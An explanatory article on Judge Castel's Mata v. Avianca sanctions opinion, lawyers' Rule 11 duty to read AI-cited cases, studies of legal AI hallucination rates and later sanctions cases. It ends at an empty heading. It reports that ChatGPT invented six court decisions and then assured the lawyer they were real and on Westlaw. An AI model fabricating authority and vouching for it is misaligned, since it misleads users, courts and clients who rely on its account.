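# Judge P. Kevin Castel on generative AI and the lawyer's duty to check: the remarks in Mata v. Avianca

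## The Mata v. Avianca case and what the judge wrote about AI

P. Kevin Castel is a judge of the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court whose territory includes Manhattan. President George W. Bush appointed him in 2003. He has held senior status since 2017, a form of semi-retirement in which federal judges can still hear cases.

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm for relying on court decisions that did not exist. (A sanction is a penalty or order that a court imposes for misconduct in a case.) The decisions came from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for AI output that reads as fact but is false or invented. Castel's opinion, which other courts have often cited, begins with a short passage on what lawyers may do with AI tools and what they must check.

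### From the injury claim to the sanctions hearing

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. A press report on the Washington Courts website dates the flight to August 2019. Mata sued in a New York state court in February 2022, and the airline moved the case to federal court under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In January 2023 Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the suit because the Convention allows only two years for such claims. Mata's lawyers replied that Avianca's own bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the two-year limit, because a bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor.

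In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Castel set out what happened next in 51 numbered findings. Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman had brought the case in state court but was not admitted to practice in Castel's court. His colleague Peter LoDuca therefore signed and filed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the legal work. On March 1, 2023, LoDuca filed Schwartz's opposition to Avianca's motion and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had checked its style but had not read any of the decisions it cited.

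In a five-page reply on March 15, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases and listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the filing. Castel then looked for the cases himself and could not find several. On April 11 he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of eight of the cited decisions or see the lawsuit dismissed, and on April 12 he added a ninth. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away.

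The affidavit that LoDuca filed on April 25 had eight documents attached. It stated that he could not locate the ninth decision and that the others might be incomplete, since they showed only what an unnamed "online database" made available. Six of the eight were fabricated authority, meaning court decisions, quotations or citations that someone offers as law although they do not exist. On May 4 Castel, in an order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), called this an "unprecedented circumstance" and told LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned. He also asked LoDuca to explain why a notary had apparently witnessed the April affidavit in January. (Schwartz later said that he had reused an old affidavit and forgotten to change the month.)

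On May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's reply, Schwartz admitted in his own affidavit that the cases came from ChatGPT. The next day, Castel extended the proceedings to Schwartz and the firm, and on June 8 he questioned both lawyers under oath. "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases," Schwartz told him, as Fortune (2023) reported. Schwartz also conceded that he had looked for the full text of one case, "Varghese", and could not find it. His testimony leaves unclear whether he looked before the March filing or only before the April affidavit. Castel noted that, either way, Schwartz knew he had not found the case before he submitted a document to the court, and did not disclose it.

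Castel issued two rulings on June 22, an opinion on sanctions and a dismissal of Mata's lawsuit. In dismissing the suit, he held that nothing, including a bankruptcy, can pause the Convention's two-year limit. The legal point Schwartz had wanted cases to support was therefore wrong, at least in Castel's court.

### How ChatGPT produced the cases

The Levidow firm worked mostly in state courts. It subscribed to a research service called Fastcase and had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two databases most American lawyers know best. Its access to federal cases on Fastcase was limited. A partner blamed a billing error, according to the reporter Lee's live courtroom notes, *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases Now Sanctions Hearing*. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT but had heard of it from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine".

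That assumption explains much of what followed. A search engine returns existing documents, whereas a language model composes new text that fits the request and resembles its training data. Legal citations are easy to imitate because they have a rigid format of names, volume, page, court and year.

Schwartz gave the court his chat history, which shows the exchange step by step. His first prompt asked for only one side's argument, telling ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT described the treaty and bankruptcy law in general terms, said the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, and then stated that a bankruptcy does pause the limitations period. Castel pointed out in a footnote that courts have generally held that the treaty is meant to set a uniform time limit across countries. ChatGPT's first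 answer cited no cases.

Schwartz then asked ChatGPT for cases, typing "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings in federal cases", "show me more cases" and "give me some cases". He worded each prompt as if such cases existed. Castel found that "the chatbot complied by making them up." According to Lee's notes from the hearing, Castel asked Schwartz whether he had ever asked ChatGPT what the law was, or only for a case to support him.

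Schwartz received summaries and excerpts, never a full decision, and he quoted from them in the March filing. He later told the court that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. Under questioning, he agreed that Fastcase had given him nothing to supplement, apart from confirming that two of ChatGPT's cases were real. Castel added a footnote from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which the March Hare offers more tea to Alice, who has not had any.

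Screenshots show that Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw, on LexisNexis and in the Federal Reporter, the printed series of federal appeals decisions. Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. His May affidavit suggested that the answers had misled him into trusting the cases. In June he said that he had asked only after the order of May 4, when he already had doubts, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was responding "without regard for the truth". Castel held the change in his account against him. Under either account, ChatGPT's assurance was not independent evidence that the cases existed, because the same process had generated the citations. Schwartz could have obtained such evidence by searching for a citation on a free case-law site,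 and he testified that he knew of such sites.

### The fake "Varghese" decision

The March filing led with *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Castel went through it line by line. It is the opinion's best example of a fabricated decision that looks right at a glance but is clearly flawed when read closely.

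"Varghese" looked plausible because it had a docket number, a Federal Reporter citation and a panel of three real judges, and it addressed the exact question in Mata's case. But the docket number belonged to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the cited page fell inside a decision of a different appeals court. One of the three judges, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on the Fifth Circuit. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit told Castel that no one named Varghese had been a party there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010.

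The decision's account of the case was also inconsistent. It begins with Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes the complaint of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) as a tactical response to losing in the lower court, but soon afterward he is in Chapter 13 (a repayment plan), with no explanation. The text stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

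"Varghese" also cites other invented cases, such as *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.*; the case at that citation is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. Some of its other references are harder to catch because they are partly correct. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court case, but it dates from 1996, has a different citation and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay. *Zicherman* as cited in "Varghese" was the ninth decision that Castel had demanded, and LoDuca reported that he could not find it. "Varghese" cites *In re Rimstat* as authority on bankruptcy. The name and citation are correct, but the case is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, which a lawyer who checked only that it existed would have missed.

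The other fakes had similar faults. One of them, "Petersen", cites itself as precedent.

Castel never used the word "hallucination" in his 34-page opinion, though readers today would apply it to all of this. He wrote "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent", words that describe the papers in front of him, not how the software generated them.

### The opening page

Castel's remarks on AI come before any of these facts. He began by writing that good lawyers appropriately get help from junior colleagues, law students, contract lawyers, legal encyclopedias and databases such as Westlaw. He then treated AI as another such aid, writing that technological advances are commonplace and that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". He limited this permission to reliable tools but did not define "reliable".

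Castel, citing Rule 11, wrote that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their ...". He said that the lawyers and their firm had abandoned their responsibilities by submitting the fake opinions and then standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed.

In the rest of the passage, Castel wrote that fake opinions harm the opposing party, the court, the client, the judges and parties named in them, and public trust in the law. He added that the case would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

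### Rule 11, and how much the remarks bind

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers presented in civil lawsuits in the US federal courts. Anyone who presents a paper, whether an attorney or a person without one, certifies after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" that its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing the law. A court cannot punish a lawyer under the rule merely for being wrong about the law or for making an argument that is unlikely to succeed. But the rule does not excuse fabricated authority because, as Castel briefly explained, a fake opinion is not existing law and citing one gives no honest ground for changing the law.

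The certification also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns after filing that a citation is false and does not withdraw it can break the rule. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, without a motion from Avianca, he could impose sanctions only if he found subjective bad faith, which means knowing or deliberate wrongdoing, not carelessness. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith.

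American lawyers distinguish an opinion's holding, which decides the dispute, from dicta, which are remarks the judge could have left out without changing the result. Castel held that these lawyers violated Rule 11 in bad faith and that their firm shares the responsibility. His sentence permitting reliable AI tools is a dictum, because no one had asked him to rule on whether lawyers may use AI at all, and the penalty would have been the same without that sentence. The sentence about the gatekeeping role is closer to the holding, because it restates in general terms the rule on which the sanctions rest.

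Neither sentence binds another judge, because a trial court's decision is only persuasive authority outside its own case. Other courts may follow it if they find it convincing, but even Castel's colleagues in the same district are free to disagree.

### The sanctions

Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000, payable to the court within 14 days. LoDuca, Schwartz and the firm owed it jointly and severally, so the court could demand the full sum from any of them but collect it only once.

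He also ordered them to send letters within the same 14 days. They had to send Mata the opinion, the hearing transcript and the April 25 filing with its fake cases. They also had to write to each judge falsely named as an author of the six fake opinions, enclosing the one that bore that judge's name.

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter a repetition, and Castel explained why he imposed nothing harsher. He believed the lawyers' remorse was sincere, they had no disciplinary record, and the case had already received considerable publicity. He awarded no legal fees because Avianca had not asked for any, and he ordered no training because the firm had already arranged a course on AI. He also did not require an apology, since "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". Carrier Management (2023) reported that the firm said it would comply with the order.

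Castel based the sanctions on Rule 11 and, in the alternative, on the court's inherent power to discipline those who appear before it. He also quoted New York's professional rule against false statements to a court, but did not base the sanctions on it. Summaries sometimes make the ruling broader than it was. For example, Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, lists a violation of that rule.

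### Castel's later silence on AI

As far as the public record shows, the opinion is the only place where Castel has set out his views on AI. His *Individual Practices in Civil Cases* (2025), the rules for lawyers who appear before him, cover matters such as page limits and exhibit labels. He amended them in March 2025, almost two years after *Mata*, and they contain nothing on AI. The Ropes & Gray list for New York, which runs to December 2025, has no other entry under his name.

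Some of Castel's colleagues have written special rules on AI. Since October 2025, Judge Vernon Broderick of the same court has required parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a filing and to certify that they have independently verified whatever the tool drafted. Castel has not done the same. He may have had various reasons, but his decision is consistent with the opening page of his Mata opinion, which bases the duty to check on "existing rules".

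## What makes AI assistance proper, and what a lawyer must check

The opening page of the *Mata* opinion implies a short argument. Lawyers properly get help from people and databases, and a reliable AI tool is another such aid, so they may use it. But they are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, so they must check what the tool produces before filing it.

The weakest step is the comparison between AI and the older aids, because they fail in different ways. A lawyer who searches a database for a case that does not exist gets no result. A junior lawyer may misread a case but seldom makes one up, and a supervisor can ask where the case came from. A chatbot can generate a citation to a case that does not exist, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz.

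The two kinds of tool have also become harder to tell apart. Castel named Westlaw and LexisNexis as examples of proper help, and both now include generative AI. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Although the documents are real, the search can return a case from the wrong state or one that a higher court has overruled, and the model can misdescribe even the right case.

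### How reliable the tools are

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools on the Westlaw platform. The researchers registered their 202 legal questions in advance, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Some came from bar exam preparation, some depended on the jurisdiction or the date, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. An answer could therefore count as hallucinated even if every case it cited was real.

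By that test the tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without a database. The broader definition covers errors like one made by Lexis+ AI. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and the link in this answer did lead to a real document.

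Those figures describe products from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The newest measurements, in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), cover eight other retrieval systems, which researchers, not vendors, built from two search methods and four language models. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The best system, which used GPT-5, had such errors in 8% of its answers on a French-language civil code and 20% on the EU's data protection law. Most of the faulty answers had only one bad claim, which is better for accuracy but makes the error harder to spot.

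In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted only the crudest errors, where the case did not exist or its name and citation did not match. The error rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models, so the last figure describes an older model, but the rise shows that a newer model is not always safer.

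Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) reports the experiment closest to what went wrong in *Mata*, where Schwartz was looking for authority that did not exist. Demir gave models passages from real court opinions and asked them to choose which holding the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had removed the right answer, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Because the models were mostly inexpensive and Demir ran them at low reasoning settings, the result is weak evidence about the best systems and more informative about the quick, cheap query a busy lawyer might make.

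None of these numbers gives an error rate for people, which matters because Castel also compared AI with junior lawyers. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals, put 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and to lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, sources and presentation without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%, although the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. The most widely used legal research products were not in the study, vendors could withdraw before publication, and Vals has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Even so, it is hard to argue that AI is not "reliable" if the standard is a lawyer's research without generative AI.

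Castel may have meant something else by "reliable", such as that the tool cites only real cases, but the opinion does not settle this. Jae Lee, the lawyer in a later New York case, told the court that ChatGPT had earlier given her reliable information, including where to find a key for antique furniture. A lawyer's good experience with a tool on one task is poor evidence that it is reliable for another.

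### Reasonable inquiry and bad faith

The word "reliable" matters much less once the duty to check applies, because a lawyer does not meet that duty by trusting a good source. LoDuca never used ChatGPT. He relied on a colleague of more than 25 years, the sort of help that Castel's first sentence approves, and Castel sanctioned him anyway. Rule 11 also does not regulate how a lawyer finds a case, so a lawyer who gets ideas from a poor chatbot, then looks up and reads every case before citing it, has done what the rule requires.

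How much checking is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The lawyers in *Mata* cited *Braun v. Zhiguo Fu*, a 2015 case in which a junior lawyer had signed a complaint containing a false statement about the client's shares. The court did not sanction that lawyer, who had relied on the client's signed verification, a partner's communications with the client and the firm's own files. Castel distinguished the case because nothing suggested that the junior lawyer had reason to suspect a falsehood. LoDuca, by contrast, knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited.

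The words "later advocating", which date from 1993, impose a continuing duty. Castel treated a failure to correct a false statement in a pending motion as advocating it, so a lawyer can breach the duty by staying silent. Neither lawyer ever asked to withdraw the March filing, even after admitting that the cases were fake.

Some sanctions, however, require more than a breach of the duty. When an opponent seeks sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the lawyer does neither, the court can punish objectively unreasonable conduct, whatever the lawyer believed. When a judge raises the matter, as Castel did, the lawyer gets no such grace period, and the judge may be accuser, fact finder and sentencer at once. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above Castel's, therefore treats the procedure as similar to contempt and requires subjective bad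 faith. The higher standard is also meant to leave lawyers room to argue hard for their clients. Castel's alternative ground, the court's inherent power, also required bad faith.

Castel assessed each lawyer separately and found that each had acted in bad faith, though for different reasons. LoDuca had read none of the cases in the March filing and had done nothing else to check the law. Castel wrote that an inadequate inquiry may merely be unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry was an act of bad faith. This seems to go beyond carelessness because LoDuca knew that he had not checked the cases, even though he did not know they were fake, and his signature certified that he had made an inquiry. Castel cited an earlier decision in which a false claim to personal knowledge could amount to bad faith even if the person was confused about the underlying facts. He also relied on LoDuca's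 lie about the vacation and his failure to read Avianca's reply.

Castel applied the doctrine of conscious avoidance to Schwartz. Under this doctrine, the law can treat people as knowing a fact if they were aware that it was probably true and avoided confirming it. Negligence, foolishness, or a sincere belief that the fact was false does not meet this test. Schwartz claimed such a belief, saying he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. Castel did not accept that this belief had lasted until May. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, understood that Castel could not find the cases either, and failed to find "Varghese" himself.

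Castel tied Schwartz's violation to the April affidavit rather than to his original research. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," he wrote. Careless use of ChatGPT would therefore not have been enough for the finding of bad faith behind these sanctions. A lawyer who made some attempt to check, missed the fakes and withdrew the filing as soon as Avianca objected would still have fallen short of the gatekeeping role, but Castel would have had little basis for finding bad faith.

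### Reading what is cited

Courts have other ways to respond to carelessness. In *Park v. Kim*, decided in January 2024, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a reply brief by a lawyer named Lee that cited only two court decisions, one of them invented by ChatGPT. Lee had spent considerable time looking for a case to support a point she thought uncontroversial. When she found none, she turned to ChatGPT and cited the case it gave her without having read it. Without making a finding of bad faith, the judges referred her to the court's Grievance Panel, which investigates lawyers' conduct, and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling.

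The judges quoted Castel on why a fake opinion is not existing law, then said what his general duty requires at a minimum. Rule 11 requires lawyers, "at the very least", to read what they cite and so confirm that the authorities exist and are valid. The judges could think of no other way to ensure that an argument has a basis in law. This instruction is more useful to a practicing lawyer than the phrase "gatekeeping role", and the court's rulings bind Castel and the other federal trial judges in New York.

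When reading a cited case, a lawyer must check more than whether it exists. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable. The authority has to support that particular claim, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. A lawyer who only finds a matching name in a database has ruled out another invented case like "Varghese", but not a real case cited for the wrong point.

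One objection is that this reading uses up the time AI was supposed to save. Magesh and colleagues quote law firms' assessment of AI products, which found that the need to verify answers made efficiency gains "difficult to measure". The burden may also be growing. According to Liu and colleagues, newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document than GPT-3.5 did and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to check. Some lawyers caught with false citations have told courts that they lacked the time.

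The reply is that lawyers had a duty to do this work before AI existed. Someone who finds a case on Westlaw has to read it too. AI can save time on searching and drafting, but a lawyer who also skips the reading has not done the whole job. The objection is strongest when reading was already nearly all of the work, as with a narrow research question that depends on two or three cases.

Software may take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 legal search tools to find them. It caught 84% of the errors, though only 53% of the wrong page references, and its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Demir paired a generative model with a cheaper model that only estimates the probability of each option. Accepting an answer only when the two agreed halved the wrong citations but sent more items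 to a person for review. A lawyer can use tools like these to decide where to look first, but they do not meet the standard in *Park v. Kim*, which requires the lawyer to have read the case.

### Special rules on AI

Lee suggested that the court advise lawyers to be cautious with the new technology. The judges acknowledged that several courts had proposed or adopted rules on AI, but wrote that a licensed attorney does not need such a rule to know that her filings must be accurate. Castel likewise relied on "existing rules".

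Other judges have spelled the duty out. In May 2023, while Castel was still considering sanctions, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court in Dallas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate later that year but decided against it in 2024. The federal court for eastern Texas instead reminded lawyers that Rule 11 applies to AI output, while the federal court for eastern Missouri told self-represented litigants not to use generative AI for drafting. Judge Broderick's 2025 rule in Castel's court requires disclosure and verification. More recently, as Demir reports, Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should represent that its citations, quotations and holdings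 are not fabricated. California's state bar has proposed amending its rule on honesty toward courts to include a duty to verify citations.

Such rules most help people who do not know the risk. Self-represented litigants are often unaware that AI can invent cases, and many have no access to a commercial database. The benefit for lawyers is less obvious, but a certificate could make it easier to decide whether a lawyer acted in bad faith, a problem Castel faced. A lawyer who certifies that she has verified every citation, when she has verified none, has knowingly told the court something false, so the judge would not need to work out what she suspected about ChatGPT.

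One objection to special rules for AI is that they repeat Rule 11. Another is that generative AI is increasingly hard to separate from other research tools. A lawyer using Westlaw may be using it, and a duty to disclose AI use works only if lawyers know they have used it. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The Texas proposal avoids the difficulty of identifying AI use because it covers fabricated citations from any source.

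### AI answers in web searches

Two English cases suggest that lawyers may not always know when they are using generative AI. In June 2025 the High Court rebuked Sarah Forey, who had been a trainee barrister when she supplied five fabricated citations. According to Law360's *England and Wales High Court rebukes lawyers for non-existent AI-generated authorities* (2025), she accepted that they may have come from AI summaries of Google or Safari search results. The court decided not to begin contempt proceedings. Forey may have used a real search engine and received generated text, whereas Schwartz mistook a chatbot for a search engine.

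The later case concerns a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the body that prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales. In April 2026 she decided to continue the prosecution of a child and wrote a record of her reasons. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the record referred three times to a 2024 appeal decision called *R v J*. After the CPS disclosed the record in October, the child's lawyers discovered that no such decision exists, and both sides agreed on this.

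It is uncertain how the fictitious citation got there. The prosecutor told the court that she had made a citation error and had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The Guardian "understands" that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The High Court did not say where the reference came from. It called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, according to the judgment quoted in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026). The judges decided that the legal principles in her record were not wrong, whatever case she had cited for them.

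The two rulings do not conflict, because Castel was deciding whether to punish lawyers and the English judges were deciding whether a prosecution could go ahead. But the English case shows a limit in Castel's reasoning, since Rule 11 applies to papers presented to a court, and the prosecutor's record began as an internal document explaining a decision that already affected a child. An American lawyer who wrote a similar record would not have to certify it under Rule 11. The practical test from *Park v. Kim* would still have worked, because anyone who tried to read *R v J* would have failed to find it.

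## The harms that fabricated court decisions cause

Near the start of his *Mata* opinion, Castel listed seven harms that fake court decisions cause, some more firmly than others. He wrote that the opponent "wastes" time and money and that the court loses time for other work, but that the client "may be deprived" of real arguments and that the harm to reputations is "potential". He stated without qualification that fake decisions promote cynicism about the courts, though he cited no evidence. He added that a future litigant "may be tempted" to defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Only the first two harms clearly occurred in *Mata*, and later cases provide better evidence about the rest.

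### Time and money

Avianca's lawyers had to search for cases that did not exist and work out that the few cited cases they could find did not support Mata's argument. The cost of this work is unknown because Avianca did not ask for its legal fees.

Fabricated decisions also take up court time. Castel looked for the cases himself, issued several orders, held a hearing and wrote a 34-page opinion. For each of the three fakes attributed to federal courts, he traced the docket number and the citation to the real cases they belonged to. All this work arose from a motion to dismiss that depended on one question of treaty law.

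Castel declined to impose sanctions under 28 U.S.C. § 1927, a federal statute that covers lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously", because he wrote that the fake cases had not caused delay. This is slightly surprising, since LoDuca had gained an extra week with a false story about a vacation. But a week is short compared with the five months between Avianca's motion and Castel's ruling.

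### What Mata lost

The March filing left Mata with almost no arguments based on real precedents. Of the genuine authorities it cited, Castel found only one that supported the point LoDuca cited it for and another that did so in part.

The fabricated decisions probably made no difference to the result. On the day he issued the sanctions, Castel also dismissed the suit because it was filed too late, and better research would not have changed that. If the flight was in August 2019, the treaty's two-year limit ran out about six months before Mata filed this suit, and long before Schwartz tried ChatGPT. But Mata may have lost good advice. A lawyer who had searched properly and found nothing could have told him early in 2023 that his claim was weak, or built an honest argument for an appeal.

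Mata also risked losing his suit because of his lawyers' conduct. In April, Castel had warned that he would dismiss it if LoDuca did not produce the cases. In a later case, another judge of the same court did end a client's case because of a lawyer's conduct.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment against a company in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* because its lawyer kept filing false citations. The company therefore lost without a ruling on its arguments.

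The toy company Flycatcher had sued Affable Avenue and several other businesses for trademark infringement and unfair competition. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking Failla to dismiss the claims. By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Another eight were real but did not contain the words he quoted from them. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the errors and sent Feldman a list. Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull then told Failla himself.

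Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His reply quoted Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, invoked the scribes of ancient Assyria, and contrasted his own conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. It also included what looked like a quotation from Castel's opinion, but the words came from an article on a law firm's website. In August, two weeks before the hearing on his conduct, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. At the hearing he said he had put his first brief through three rounds of AI review, and he admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw at a bar association library but said he had not had time to go.

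Failla wrote that she did not oppose using AI for legal research and writing. She objected that Feldman had refused to verify his filings and had not been honest once the errors came to light. She found bad faith, then considered the five factors that courts in her circuit generally weigh before they end a case as a sanction: whether the misconduct was intentional, how far it harmed the injured party, whether it formed a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected it, and whether it was likely to happen again. None of these factors concerns what the client knew, and on that point she cited *Link v. Wabash*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision that holds clients responsible for what their lawyers do.

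The sanction almost certainly harmed the client further. On the same day, Failla decided the other defendants' motion to dismiss in a separate opinion, so they got a ruling on their arguments and Affable did not. There are still serious arguments for the sanction. Feldman had ignored repeated warnings, everyone else in the lawsuit was spending time on his errors, and clients usually bear the consequences of their choice of lawyer. A lost case may also deter other lawyers more than a fine would.

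But Failla could have removed Feldman and given Affable time to find another lawyer. She wrote that she had carefully considered lesser sanctions, but did not explain why this one would not have worked. Another federal judge did this in a Massachusetts insurance dispute in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A lawyer had used fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings, the same number as Feldman. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

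Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) called Failla's sanction a "rare step", but courts have penalized clients in other cases too. Ropes & Gray list *Grymes v. Fodera*, from November 2025, in which a New York court responded to a lawyer's AI-generated citation by permanently denying his client's motion for summary judgment, a request to win without a trial. The court also ordered the lawyer to pay $2,000 and the opponents' legal fees.

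In *LeTennier*, another New York case, the court distinguished between the lawyer's conduct and the client's. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* explains that the court fined the lawyer $5,000 over the hallucinations, then fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. The client's fine had some connection to the client's own conduct, because the client had filed several motions in person. Failla's opinion contains no comparable finding about Affable.

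In *Flycatcher*, the first harm can also be measured in dollars. Failla allowed MacMull to apply for his fees, partly under § 1927, the statute that Castel had declined to use. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. Law360's summary does not name him, but he is almost certainly Feldman, because it says the judge had already imposed "case-terminating sanctions" on him over false AI citations, and Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* used the same phrase for Failla's ruling in February. If so, the money went to lawyers on Feldman's own side of the lawsuit. Castel's list mentions only the opposing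 party's costs, but a co-defendant may also have to pay to expose a fake.

### The judges and companies named in the fakes

The six fake decisions in *Mata* carried the names of real judges, but there is no sign that they hurt the judges' reputations. By the time the public heard of the decisions, it also knew that ChatGPT had written them. Castel called the harm to reputation "potential", which seems right, but he took it seriously enough to have the lawyers notify the judges.

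Castel also compared the fabricated decisions to forgery. 18 U.S.C. § 505 makes it a crime to knowingly forge a federal judge's signature or a federal court's seal. In *United States v. Reich*, Sonia Sotomayor, who had not yet joined the Supreme Court, explained that the statute is meant to protect the integrity of court proceedings, so it applies whether or not the forger wants anyone's money. The lawyer in that case had circulated a forged magistrate judge's order, which led his adversary to withdraw a pending application. In another case, a defendant went to prison for 15 months for using counterfeit orders.

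Castel concluded that the *Mata* lawyers had not violated § 505, because the fake opinions bore no signature or seal. He said only that the opinions raised "similar concerns". Both forged orders and fake opinions misuse a court's authority, but a forged order is more immediately dangerous because the person it is addressed to may obey it before anyone checks, whereas a fake precedent does harm only if a judge or an opponent believes it.

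The fake opinions in *Mata* also risked harming companies by attributing invented conduct to them. "Varghese" describes China Southern Airlines turning away a passenger and filing for bankruptcy in China. "Miller", also fake, concerns the real crash of United Airlines Flight 585 in 1991 and claims that United filed for bankruptcy in December 1992. Castel found no public record of any such filing around that time and noted that United appears to have filed in 2002. A reader who came across "Miller" on its own could easily believe the earlier date, since the crash and the airline are real, though Castel cited no evidence that anyone did.

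Fake cases can also spread by accident, even through lawyers who know they are fake. In the first footnote of his opinion, Castel described a brief that lawyers for Schwartz and the firm filed to defend them against sanctions. The first version listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities, the list of sources at the front of a brief. The lawyers soon noticed and corrected the error themselves, and Castel called it an "innocent mistake".

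Feldman's false quotation from *Mata* is a small example of the same harm. It credited Castel with a sentence he had not written, in a filing meant to show that Feldman could be trusted with citations.

### Harber v HMRC

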